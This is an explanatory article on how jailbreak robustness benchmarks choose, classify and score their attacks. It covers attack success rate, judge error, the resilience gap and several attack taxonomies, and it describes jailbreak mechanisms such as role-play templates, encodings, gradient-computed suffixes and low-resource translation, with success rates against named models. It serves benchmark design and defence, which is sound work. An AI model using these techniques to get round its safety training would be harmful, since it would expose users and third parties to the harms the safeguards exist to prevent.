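# Selecting and maintaining the set of attacks in a jailbreak robustness benchmark

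## What an attack suite is and what its scores mean

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak attack rewrites or reframes such a request so that the model answers it. The attacker might present the request as fiction, encode it in a cipher, or claim an authority they do not have. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, treat jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, in which any text that reaches a model, including a retrieved web page or a tool's output, can divert it from its instructions. In a jailbreak, the user writes that text to get around the safety rules.

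A jailbreak robustness benchmark runs a set of these attacks, its attack suite, against several models and reports how often they succeed against each model. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds AI benchmarks with companies and academics, released a draft of one in 2025 and a first full version in 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the full version for eight models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Attacks based on role-play and templates drew harmful responses 35.7% of the time, averaged over the models. For encodings, direct commands to override the rules and small perturbations of the prompt, the averages were between 12.0% and 14.9%. A suite made up mostly of role-play attacks will therefore make the same eight models look much weaker than a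 suite made up mostly of encodings.

### The harm and the means of getting it

A hazard is the kind of harm a user requests help with, such as violent crime or defamation. An attack is the method used to get the model to help. The two vary independently, so the same role-play can be used for a request about weapons or about defamation. Maple and colleagues distinguish both from risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. A benchmark success rate does not measure risk because it leaves out how often people would try the attack and how much damage would follow.

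Because hazards and attacks are separate, a benchmark can pair each attack with each hazard. The MLCommons suite covers eleven hazards with 24 seed prompts each (a seed prompt is the plain harmful request, before any attack), and it applies attacks from every category of its taxonomy to these 264 seeds. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also keeps its list of harmful behaviours separate from its attack methods. If a suite tried encodings only on hacking requests and role-play only on hate speech, nobody could tell whether a high score came from the attack or the hazard.

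Seed prompts have to be harmful for an attack's score to be meaningful, because an attack that gets an answer to a harmless question has bypassed no safeguard. Sometimes the seeds are not harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 seed prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Without any attack, those prompts had "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. Of the ten seeds about political activities, complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and complying with the other two would not violate it.

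### One test from seed to score

Take a seed from the violent-crimes category, a plain request for help in hurting someone. A paired test runs as follows.

1. The benchmark sends the seed unchanged to the target model, the model under test, and stores the response as the baseline.
2. An attack transforms the seed. A role-play attack, for instance, keeps the request but hands it to a character in an invented scene.
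3. The benchmark sends the transformed prompt to the same model, in a fresh conversation and with the same settings.
4. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, reads each response alongside the original seed and decides whether it is harmful.
5. Each decision enters the score as 1 (harmful) or 0 (safe).

In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, with $P$ for the seed, $\tau$ for the transformation, $L$ for the target model and $J$ for the judge, the attacked half of the test comes down to one expression:

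$$J\big(L(\tau(P));\,P\big) \in \{0,1\}$$

The settings in step 3 matter more than they may seem to. When Mazeika and colleagues varied only the maximum response length for models of the 2023–24 generation, success rates changed by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges then in use.

Step 4 is difficult because responses rarely divide cleanly into refusals and full compliance. A model may condemn a crime and then explain how to commit it. The MLCommons judge therefore gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for giving information that helps someone carry it out. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response harmful, so a response counts as harmful if it condemns the act but gives instructions, or if it approves of the act without giving any. For the other two hazards, privacy and sexual content, only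 the score for helpful information counts.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked prompts whose responses the judge calls harmful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacked prompts with a harmful response}}{\text{attacked prompts evaluated}}$$

If a benchmark sends 200 attacked prompts and the judge calls 50 of the responses harmful, the ASR is 25%.

The formula doesn't specify how many tries the attacker gets at each request, and an ASR reported without that number is close to meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher-scoring attack drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one, while the other drew a single response. With 392 tries, a request that works only once in a hundred attempts will succeed at least once with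 probability $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain seeds to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using no attack but increasing the randomness of the model's output. Counting a seed as broken if any of the 50 responses was harmful gave a rate of 0.83. The best attack in the study that supplied the seeds had scored 0.88 on that model, under a slightly different judge.

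Errors by the judge also move the rate. Suppose the judge catches a share $t$ of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. A model whose true rate is $\alpha$ will then score, on average,

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Two models that each give harmful responses to exactly half of the attacks can score 60% and 46%, even if the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one model and towards "safe" on the other. This example is hypothetical, but real judges make errors large enough for this to matter. Against human labels, the judge in MLCommons v1.0 missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it flagged safe responses at that rate throughout the benchmark, a model that never said anything harmful would score 37.9%, yet the eight models together scored 18.65%. The judge must therefore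 have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled sample, so the sample's error rates can't simply be used to correct the published scores. Maple and colleagues also advise against reading the absolute rates as precise.

### Resilience gap

An ASR mixes what the attack achieved with what the model would have said anyway. The resilience gap takes out the second part. It is the safe-response rate on plain seeds minus the safe-response rate under attack:

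$$\text{Resilience gap} = \text{safe rate}_{\text{plain}} - \text{safe rate}_{\text{attacked}}$$

In an example from MLCommons, a model responds safely 80% of the time to plain prompts and 60% of the time under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the ASR is calculated by pooling the same attacked responses, the gap also equals the ASR minus the rate of harmful responses to plain prompts.

It follows that two models with the same ASR can have very different gaps. Say that models A and B both give harmful responses to 20% of attacked prompts. Model A gave them to 2% of the plain seeds and model B to 18%. A's gap is 18 points and B's is 2. The attacks broke something in A, whereas B was already giving harmful answers to people who simply asked. The MLCommons results contain the same pattern across hazards, pooled over the eight models:

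| Hazard | Harmful, plain seeds | Harmful, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Violent crimes and suicide look about equally well defended under attack and differ only in the gap between their baseline and attacked scores. But the baselines rest on few unsafe responses. Each hazard has 192 plain responses (24 seeds across eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three responses. Maple and colleagues also chose seeds that most of a panel of twelve screening models had handled safely, which would tend to lower the baseline and leave more safe responses that attacks could turn unsafe.

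A small gap doesn't show that a model is safe, because the gap is zero both for a model that answers every harmful request and for one that refuses every request, even harmless ones. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs the ASR, since users will see the harmful responses whatever caused them. The gap is for an engineer who wants to know how much the attacks increased harmful responses.

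Negative gaps are harder to interpret. Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer harmful responses under attack than to plain seeds, though in the 2025 draft version MLCommons found that none of 39 systems scored better under attack. A model may misunderstand a disguised request and so give a harmless answer, or the judge may fail to decode a disguised response. The model may also have learned to recognise and refuse prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The v1.0 data cannot separate these explanations. Immunity seems unlikely for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least, since FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, describes its defences as brittle in *Security Stress Test*.

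### Three distinctions between attacks

A static attack stays the same regardless of the target model's outputs, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defences. A single-turn attack consists of one message, and a multi-turn attack uses several. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker can also inspect its internals, such as its weights.

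A static attack can take more than one turn. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), counts a scripted follow-up message as static because its wording does not depend on the target model's response. It also counts a rewrite by a language model as static, provided that the rewriting model never sees the target's response. The MLCommons v1.0 suite is static, single-turn and black-box throughout.

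### Four claims that a suite may have to support

A score describes how a particular model responded to particular prompts, but readers nearly always want to conclude more than that. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this description from inferences about untested requests and attacks, and from judgments that one system is safer than another. To support more than the description, a benchmark has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests its seeds represent, and the conditions under which its attacker works. People try to support at least four claims with such scores, and each claim requires a different set of attacks.

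An attack suite can be used to show that a model meets a minimum standard. A suite for this purpose should contain attacks that anyone can find and that competent developers already stop, and its pass mark should be set in advance. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard takes this approach for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It tests for universal jailbreaks, which Timm and colleagues define as attacks that work on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of those domains. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Failing such a test is strong evidence of neglect, because the defences exist and competitors use them, but passing it is weak evidence of security. Brand-new attacks don't belong in this suite, because a developer could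 fail to stop one without neglecting any known problem.

The claim that one model is more robust than another needs a suite with separability, meaning that its scores distinguish the models. Attacks that fail on every model, or succeed on every model, do not help rank them. FAR.AI's suite easily separates Grok 4.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cannot rank GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Fable 5, because both scored zero. The models must also face the same attacks with the same number of tries, and none of them should have served as a development model, on which the builders tuned the attacks. Even then, the ranking may hold only for the versions of each attack that the builders happened to pick. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found for two attack families that the best single configuration missed prompts that other configurations of the same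 attack could break. There is also no agreed standard to use instead, as the research organisation GovAI notes for biological misuse in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

Developers more often want to know whether a new version has got worse than the last. For that, they need to keep the seeds, judge, settings and a core of anchor attacks the same from one round to the next. The average gap in the MLCommons benchmark fell from 19.8 points in the draft version to 7.57 in v1.0, but Maple and colleagues decline to call this progress because the models, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed. The suite must also be broad enough to show when a model gets worse in one area while improving in another. Timm and colleagues found that an expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5,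 but at least as many as before in each of the other four domains. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) suggests holding back a deployment when results on the most effective kinds of attack get worse. A model can improve on a bad predecessor and still be easy to break, so FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) criticises developers who compare their models only with their own earlier ones.

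The most demanding claim is that a model would withstand a real attacker. Real attackers choose their methods after seeing what fails, so the suite would need adaptive attacks aimed at the model's specific defences, and as much time and money as the attacker would have. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. The worst-case rate may be far higher than that bound. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with developers on systems such as GPT-5, Davies reported that his team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested.

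## Deciding which attacks may enter

There are far more jailbreak attacks than any benchmark can run. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 catalogued attacks. MLCommons implemented twelve for v1.0. In the 2025 draft, Goel and colleagues concluded that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics", because the two most effective attacks changed scores a great deal while the weakest barely changed them.

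### A precedent from image classification

Researchers studying image classifiers faced a similar choice earlier. Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defences looked strong only because their designers had tested them with weak or badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each defence. Three follow the classifier's gradients, which show how the output changes as the pixels change. The fourth uses random search and needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can succeed where a defence has made the gradients useless. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if it still labels the image correctly under all four attacks.

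RobustBench, a leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched soon afterwards, runs AutoAttack on submitted classifiers. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, since a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence.

Jailbreak benchmarks can't copy this design directly. The image attacks work within a numerical limit on how far the pixels may change, whereas a jailbreak can be any text of any length. The scoring also differs. AutoAttack counts the worst result for each image, so a useless fifth attack would waste computing time but not change the score. MLCommons averages over its attacks, so adding weak ones makes a model look safer. If ten attacks each succeed 30% of the time and the builder adds two that never succeed, the average falls to 25%.

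### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench in 2024 to compare attack methods as well as to test models. They had found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and three of the ten papers they tabulated had tested only one method, so they ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences. They concentrated on automated methods because testing by hand doesn't scale, and included image attacks because earlier work had sometimes found these stronger than text attacks. They don't allow anyone to tune an attack on the 410 harmful behaviours reserved for testing, but they provide 100 others for development.

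Weak attacks belong in a benchmark that compares attacks, since one of its purposes is to find out which are weak. They are less useful in a benchmark that only grades models. Such a benchmark still has reason to include several attacks, because no attack HarmBench tested worked well against every model.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, began with four attacks as baselines for later work. The first uses the model's gradients to compute a string of characters to append to the request. In the second, another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. The third combines a hand-written template with random search, and the fourth is a fixed template, which Chao and colleagues chose because it was the most popular on a public jailbreak website.

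JailbreakBench opened to outside submissions of almost any kind, including white-box and adaptive attacks, on the grounds that the field was too young to settle on one set of rules. It standardised how defences are tested but not the attacks, because adaptive attacks have to differ from one defence to the next. This is close to RobustBench's policy, and the two projects share several authors and leaderboard code.

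Submitters could use almost any kind of attack, but they could not change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or write the opening words of the model's reply. They also could not use the benchmark's judge while building an attack, since they might fool the judge rather than jailbreak the model.

### The current rules

MLCommons narrowed its scope over three releases.

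| Release | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, October 2025 (draft) | Single-turn template and encoding attacks on text models; two attacks on models that also read images | Attacks that search for a prompt by optimisation; multi-turn attacks |
| 0.7, February 2026 (method only, no scores) | A classification of single-turn attacks and rules for choosing among them | Multi-turn attacks, tampering with training, attacks hidden in outside content |
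| 1.0, 2026 | Twelve single-turn, text-only, black-box attacks, with results for eleven | Images, tool-using systems, multi-turn attacks, anything that needs a model's internals |

Drawing on version 0.7 of the benchmark, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that without a stated rationale, auditors cannot tell why an attack was included or excluded, and widely publicised styles crowd out less visible ones. They also say that a benchmark meant for procurement or regulation must state its reasons for including or excluding each attack. In v1.0, MLCommons takes attacks from academic papers, practitioner reports and community submissions, and invents none of its own. Only authorised reviewers can check the reasons for now, because MLCommons withholds the identities of the attacks.

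FAR.AI, by contrast, is setting a minimum standard, so Timm and colleagues include readily accessible static techniques. They defer attacks that search against a live target to later versions because these are often more complex and expensive. They collect ideas from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and add a few developed in house. In most cases they rewrite what they find, because they expect developers to have patched the exact wording of any widely shared prompt.

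The two organisations also give their attackers different powers. An MLCommons attacker sends one message, while a FAR.AI attacker may also write the system prompt, invent earlier turns of the conversation, supply the results of tool calls and send a scripted follow-up. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other without the results contradicting each other.

### What each criterion costs

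Benchmark builders ask for a documented mechanism so that they can classify the attack, rebuild it, and tell a developer what kind of weakness it exploited. This delays the inclusion of new attacks. By the time a technique appears in a paper, developers know about it too, and attackers who have found something better have little reason to publish it. Accepting practitioner reports and forum posts shortens the delay, but builders then have to do more work to establish what the attack does.

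Limiting the attacker's access makes results comparable, since every model faces the same kind of attacker, but it can also change the ranking. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. A single-turn suite therefore can't support a general claim about which model is more robust. In MLCommons v1.0, the black-box rule forbids attacks that use a model's weights, but all eight target models have downloadable weights, so a real attacker could use them.

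Attacks differ by orders of magnitude in how many queries and tokens they use. On Vicuna 13B v1.5, an open model from 2023, the gradient-based attack in JailbreakBench used 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens for each harmful behaviour. The attack in which a second model rewrites the request used 34 queries and 12,000 tokens. Running the gradient-based attack from scratch on all 264 MLCommons seeds would take about 68 million queries for every target model. The builder can compute the attack strings once on an open model and reuse them on other targets, which saves queries but weakens the attack. Strings computed on Vicuna succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 and 4% on GPT-4 0125 Preview.

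Independence from the attacks already chosen is harder to check, because two attacks that look different can fail for the same reason. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues collected useful data on this by sending prompts built against undefended Vicuna 13B v1.5 to the same model behind three defences. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, SmoothLLM tries several randomly altered copies of the prompt, and Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and screens what remains.

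| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based string | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| Popular template | 90% | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 69% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 88% | 68% | 24% |

The perplexity filter would look nearly perfect against a suite containing only gradient-based strings and useless against one containing only templates. A builder needs to compare attacks across models as well as defences before calling one a duplicate. The defences affect the popular template and the rewriting attack in much the same way, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 the template never worked and the rewriting attack succeeded 71% of the time.

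The last criterion is whether the judge can assess the responses an attack produces. MLCommons implemented an attack from its content framing and deception category, then dropped it from the results because of a limitation in the judge, so v1.0 has no results for that category. Two of the twelve attacks joined the suite after MLCommons had frozen the set of human-labelled responses used to check the judge, so nobody had measured the judge's accuracy on them against human labels. For the 2025 draft, Goel and colleagues had to replace an earlier judge partly because some attack prompts didn't fit in its component models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Testing the judge on a few dozen labelled responses before admitting an attack would catch many such problems, although it adds human labour for every candidate.

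### Why reported success favours attacks on older models

Published success rates go out of date, so choosing the attacks with the highest rates is unreliable, even though it looks like the easiest criterion to apply. Each rate describes the models available when the paper was written, and developers then read the paper and train against the attack.

In JailbreakBench's results, the choice of development model can change a suite's average success rate on another model by 17 points. Suppose a builder has room for two of the benchmark's four attacks and picks the two that succeed most often on Vicuna. These are the popular template (90%) and the template with random search (89%), which score 0% and 78% on GPT-4 0125 Preview, an average of 39%. Picking by success on GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 would instead select the random-search attack and the rewriting attack, which average 56% on the same GPT-4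 model.

Age is only part of the explanation. Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 13B v1.5 date from the same summer, but the popular template failed completely on Llama 2. Vicuna was easy to break, and even a weak attack can have a high success rate on an easy model. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists buggy attack software and "targets biased against particular models" among the common faults of attack algorithms.

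MLCommons found that it couldn't always reproduce published success rates, and Maple and colleagues give several reasons. Studies define success differently, and some count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal. The models originally tested may have been more susceptible than newer ones, and an attack optimised on one family of models may not work on others.

MLCommons tried different configurations of each attack on about 15 development seeds and kept those with the highest success rates on three development models: Gemma 2 9B Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. This is much better than relying on the papers, but it still favors attacks that work on older models, even if those models are a generation or two newer than the ones in the papers. Two of the targets with negative resilience gaps, Gemma 4 31B Instruct and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are later models from the makers of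 Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-R1. The three smaller target models had an average resilience gap of about 21 points. We would expect this pattern if the chosen configurations suited older and smaller models, but also if the newer, larger models were better defended.

One of the three smaller targets was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo itself, which MLCommons had used as a development model and which, in a slightly different form, had also helped to write the prompts for one attack. MLCommons noticed the second overlap only after running the tests. It calculated how much the attack could matter. If $R$ is the model's harmful-response rate over eleven equally weighted attacks and $a$ is its rate on the affected one, removing that attack lowers the total by

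$$\frac{a-R}{10} \le \frac{1-R}{10}$$

With $R$ at 0.4, for example, the reduction could not exceed 6 percentage points. MLCommons says the change would not have altered the model's grade. But the bound covers only the attack that Qwen helped write. Qwen also helped select the configurations of the other ten, and the calculation does not measure how much that raised its score.

A builder can reduce this bias by testing every candidate attack on recent development models that come from several developers and will not be targets, and by recording the date and model version with each success rate.

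### One candidate from proposal to decision

Suppose a builder in late 2026 is assembling a single-turn, text-only suite to compare current models, and someone proposes adding the popular template from JailbreakBench. The template is a role-play attack, and the suite already contains one.

| Criterion | What the builder finds |
|---|---|
| Documented mechanism | Yes: a fixed role-play frame placed around the request |
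| Evidence of success | 90% on Vicuna 13B v1.5; 0% on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 and GPT-4 0125 Preview |
| Access required | One message, no knowledge of the model's internals |
| Running cost | One query per seed |
| Independence | Doubtful, because the suite already has a role-play attack |
| Readable by the judge | Probably, since the replies are ordinary prose; a labelled trial would confirm it |

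The template easily meets the criteria for access and cost, which is why such attacks tend to accumulate in suites, but the evidence for it is poor. Chao and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI had patched the template because of its popularity, and nothing in the results suggests that it would work better on models released since. It might still belong in a minimum-standard suite, because a current model that fell for it would fail a test that three older models passed. In a comparison of current models, it would probably score zero on almost every model and lower every average.

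The builder records the decision: "We declined this attack in its published wording. It succeeded on one of four models from 2023–24, we have no evidence from current models, and it overlaps with a role-play attack already in the suite. We will reconsider if a newly written version succeeds on recent development models where the existing role-play attack fails."

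## Covering the families of attack

The builder in the last example turned down a role-play template partly because the suite already had a role-play attack. That decision depends on knowing which attacks are alike, and a count of attacks doesn't show this. A suite of twelve attacks could contain twelve rewordings of one template or twelve attacks that each work differently. A model trained to recognise the template might refuse every rewording but still comply with most of the twelve different attacks.

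Informal collections tend to become repetitive because people copy the attacks they have heard of. Maple and colleagues report that people usually favour role-play templates and invented personas. A single technique can be worded in countless ways, so a claim of coverage has to be about kinds of attack. The builder divides the known attacks into classes, writes rules for placing each attack in a class, and reports how many classes the suite covers.

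Class names do little to show where an attack belongs unless there are rules for placing attacks. MLCommons's 2025 draft describes jailbreaks under three headings: template-based, encoding-based and optimisation-based. The first two refer to features of a prompt, while the third refers to how the prompt is produced. JailbreakBench's template with random search fits both the first and third headings, so two builders running the same attack could claim to have covered different classes. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt security, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe the field as fragmented even in its definitions.

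### The MLCommons taxonomy

Version 0.7 replaced those headings with a tree that divides broad families into categories, and categories into leaves, the narrowest classes. Maple and colleagues began with six requirements, each of which should prevent a particular failure.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Include only attacks made through a single prompt | The benchmark mixes prompt attacks with poisoned training data, and nobody can tell which weakness caused a failure |
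| Divide the top level by mechanism | Encodings and rewordings share a label such as "policy evasion", which hides the defence that failed |
| Give each attack exactly one leaf | One attack appears in several classes and inflates the coverage figure |
| Divide each branch by a single criterion | Some branches follow intent and others format, so a new attack fits in several places |
| Fill every class with attacks that a builder can run | Classes stay abstract, and nobody can turn them into tests |
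| Span the major kinds of bypass | A suite full of role-play omits the attacks behind many real failures |

Maple and colleagues compared eight earlier schemes with this list of six requirements. The best of the eight met three, while the team's own scheme met all six. Because they wrote the requirements for their own benchmark, the comparison mostly shows that the earlier schemes served other purposes, such as surveying the literature or organising red-team exercises.

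The tree has four families and eight categories.

| Family | What the attacker works on | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, with the meaning unchanged | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | The way the text is represented | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Open instructions or a persona placed around the request | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
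| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of the prompt's parts | Content framing and deception; assembly from fragments |

A wrapper attack puts the request inside a structured format, such as a data file, and an assembly attack splits the request into pieces for the model to put together. The eight categories contain seventeen leaves, or lowest-level types. Plain perturbations, for example, have one leaf for changes to individual characters and another for rephrased words and sentences.

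Each attack goes under the taxonomy leaf for its dominant mechanism. A role-play scene with a few deliberate misspellings belongs under role-play if the scene is what gets the model to answer. Maple and colleagues define every leaf and list cues for what to include and exclude, so that people classifying attacks separately should reach the same answer. If the category is still unclear, a builder could run the attack with each part removed in turn. But the misspellings might matter on one model and not on another, in which case the dominant mechanism would differ between the two.

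The tree also breaks its rule that placement depends only on what an observer can see in the prompt, in at least one place. It separates plain perturbations, which someone makes by hand for a single prompt, from transfer perturbations, which are designed for reuse, usually by an automated process. Both categories have a leaf for paraphrases. If a person and a program produce the same paraphrase, the identical text belongs in both leaves, and an annotator who sees only the text cannot choose between them. Unicode characters cause a similar problem, because look-alike letters count as perturbation while invisible characters count as encoding. Before relying on the tree, a builder should have two people classify the same attacks independently and publish how often they agree.

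### How MLCommons estimated prevalence

Maple and colleagues built the tree by searching four academic databases for work from 2015 to 2025, along with code repositories and online lists. They kept English-language sources that described a single-prompt attack in enough detail to classify. A separate rule admits attacks that suddenly become prominent, if the security working group agrees that the press, practitioners or standards bodies have noticed them.

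A tree of attack families was drafted from existing classification schemes and practitioners' knowledge, and each collected attack was then placed in it. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, the definitions were tightened, and if that failed, branches were split or merged. This continued until a full pass through the collection required no further changes and every leaf contained at least one real attack.

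The prevalence figures come from the same collection. Each figure shows how large a share of the evidence a mechanism accounts for. If $n_\ell$ of the $N$ collected attacks belong to leaf $\ell$, then

$$\text{prevalence}(\ell) = \frac{n_\ell}{N}$$

Prevalence counts reusable kinds of attack, so a template with a hundred published wordings doesn't count a hundred times. Even so, it measures what people have written about, not how often attackers use a mechanism or how well it works. Allotting places in the suite in proportion to prevalence would bring back the bias towards familiar styles that the taxonomy was meant to correct. Prevalence is more useful for deciding which empty leaf of the taxonomy to fill next.

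### The three tiers and what version 1.0 covered

Since the benchmark can't run every mechanism in the tree, Maple and colleagues sort them into three tiers. Only Tier 1 affects a model's published score. They choose its mechanisms using evidence from papers and practitioners, and they aim for breadth across the families and high-quality implementations. Tiers 2 and 3 hold mechanisms for wider research and later expansion.

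Maple and colleagues write that representative coverage would in principle require an attack in each of the seventeen leaves. The twelve attacks in version 1.0 cover all eight categories, but each attack belongs to only one leaf, so at least five leaves have no attack. The results also omit the content framing category because the judge couldn't handle its only attack. Without the attacks' identities, an outsider can calculate only a range for the number of leaves covered.

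| Measure | Implemented | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 | 11 |
| Categories with an attack | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Leaves with an attack | 8 to 12 of 17 (47–71%) | 7 to 11 of 17 (41–65%) |

A builder could therefore describe the same results as covering seven-eighths of the taxonomy or less than half of it, depending on which level of the tree they count. They have to report that level with any coverage figure. Including one attack from a leaf also doesn't guarantee that the leaf is covered, because the configurations of a single attack can differ so much.

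Nor does the share of classes reached show how evenly the attacks are spread. Ecologists face the same problem when they measure the diversity of species, and one of their measures works here too. If $p_i$ is the share of the suite's attacks that belong to category $i$, the effective number of categories is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

A suite of twelve attacks with at least one in each of eight categories is most even when four categories have two attacks and the other four have one, which gives an effective number of categories of 7.2. It is most lopsided when one category has five attacks and the other seven have one each, which gives 4.5. Although both suites cover every category, the largest category in the lopsided suite would determine 42% of a score that weights all attacks equally.

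The builder could instead average within each category and then across categories. This stops a category with many attacks from dominating the score, but it gives the only attack in a category an eighth of the total, however poorly that attack represents the category.

### Other ways to classify the same attacks

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, the study whose seed prompts Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, classify attacks by how someone produces them. They ask whether the attack changes the harmful question at all and, if it does, how the attacker arrives at the new prompt. This gives six categories for their 17 attacks:

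- human-based attacks, which people wrote and shared online (3 attacks)
- obfuscation, such as encoding or translation (4)
- heuristic attacks, which mutate or randomly search for prompts (3)
- feedback-based attacks, which use gradients or scores to guide each revision (4)
- attacks written by a model fine-tuned for the purpose (2)
- attacks that leave the question alone and change the settings for generating the response (1)

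The MLCommons tree has no place for the last of these, because every branch concerns a change to the prompt. The tree also omits translation. The sixth requirement of version 0.7 lists translation among the strategies that a taxonomy should span, but the version's scope excludes attacks that use other languages. Chu and colleagues translated their questions into Zulu and recorded success rates of 79% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, although those rates include questions that the models might have answered in English anyway. The rate on Llama 3 8B was only 14%.

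*Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing taxonomies for either missing much of the variety in attacks or sorting them by type of harm. It proposes seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. The team also ran a red-teaming challenge, in which participants tried to break a model's safeguards, and measured how common each type of attack was among the attempts. These frequencies reflect how attackers behave more closely than a count of papers on each type does, though people in an organised challenge may not choose the same methods as criminals.

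*Jailbreak Foundry* gives each attack two separate labels. One is the search strategy, which is how the attacker finds a prompt. Fang and colleagues distinguish four strategies. A single pass produces one crafted prompt, while random sampling tries several candidates and keeps the best. The third strategy adapts the prompt using the attacker's own records or rules, without consulting the target, and the fourth revises it in response to the target's answers.

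The other label is the carrier, the way the prompt presents the harmful request. In the first four classes, the prompt paraphrases the request or makes it indirect, places it in a story or role, puts it into a formal structure such as code, or disguises it for the model to reconstruct. Carriers in the fifth class combine several of these methods.

The popular role-play template from the last section shows how much the schemes differ.

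| Scheme | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Overt carriers: role-play and templates | It openly gives the model a character to play |
| Chu and colleagues | Human-based | People wrote it and shared it online |
| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Impersonation | The model takes on a persona |
| Fang and colleagues | Single pass, story or role | A fixed prompt puts the request in a role |

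Chu and colleagues list this template themselves, and the other placements follow from the definitions. The differences matter when a builder counts classes. Some of the heuristic and fine-tuned attacks in *JailbreakRadar* start from templates that people wrote, and Chu and colleagues found that the results of these attacks followed trends similar to those of the templates. A suite could cover three of the six categories with role-play alone if it contained a role-play template, a mutated copy of it and a version from a fine-tuned model.

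The MLCommons categories show little about how much skill or computing power an attack demands. The same lowest-level category may contain both a hand-written story and one that took a thousand attempts to find. Giving each attack two labels, one for its category and one for the effort it demands, keeps both kinds of information but creates more classes to fill.

### Thirty attacks in a grid of twenty cells

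Four search strategies and five carriers make a grid of 20 cells. Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 published attacks with their system for turning papers into working code, so their collection is a good test of the grid. The 30 attacks occupy 12 of the 20 cells, and 16 of the attacks use a single pass. These counts are provisional, and a recount could move a few attacks.

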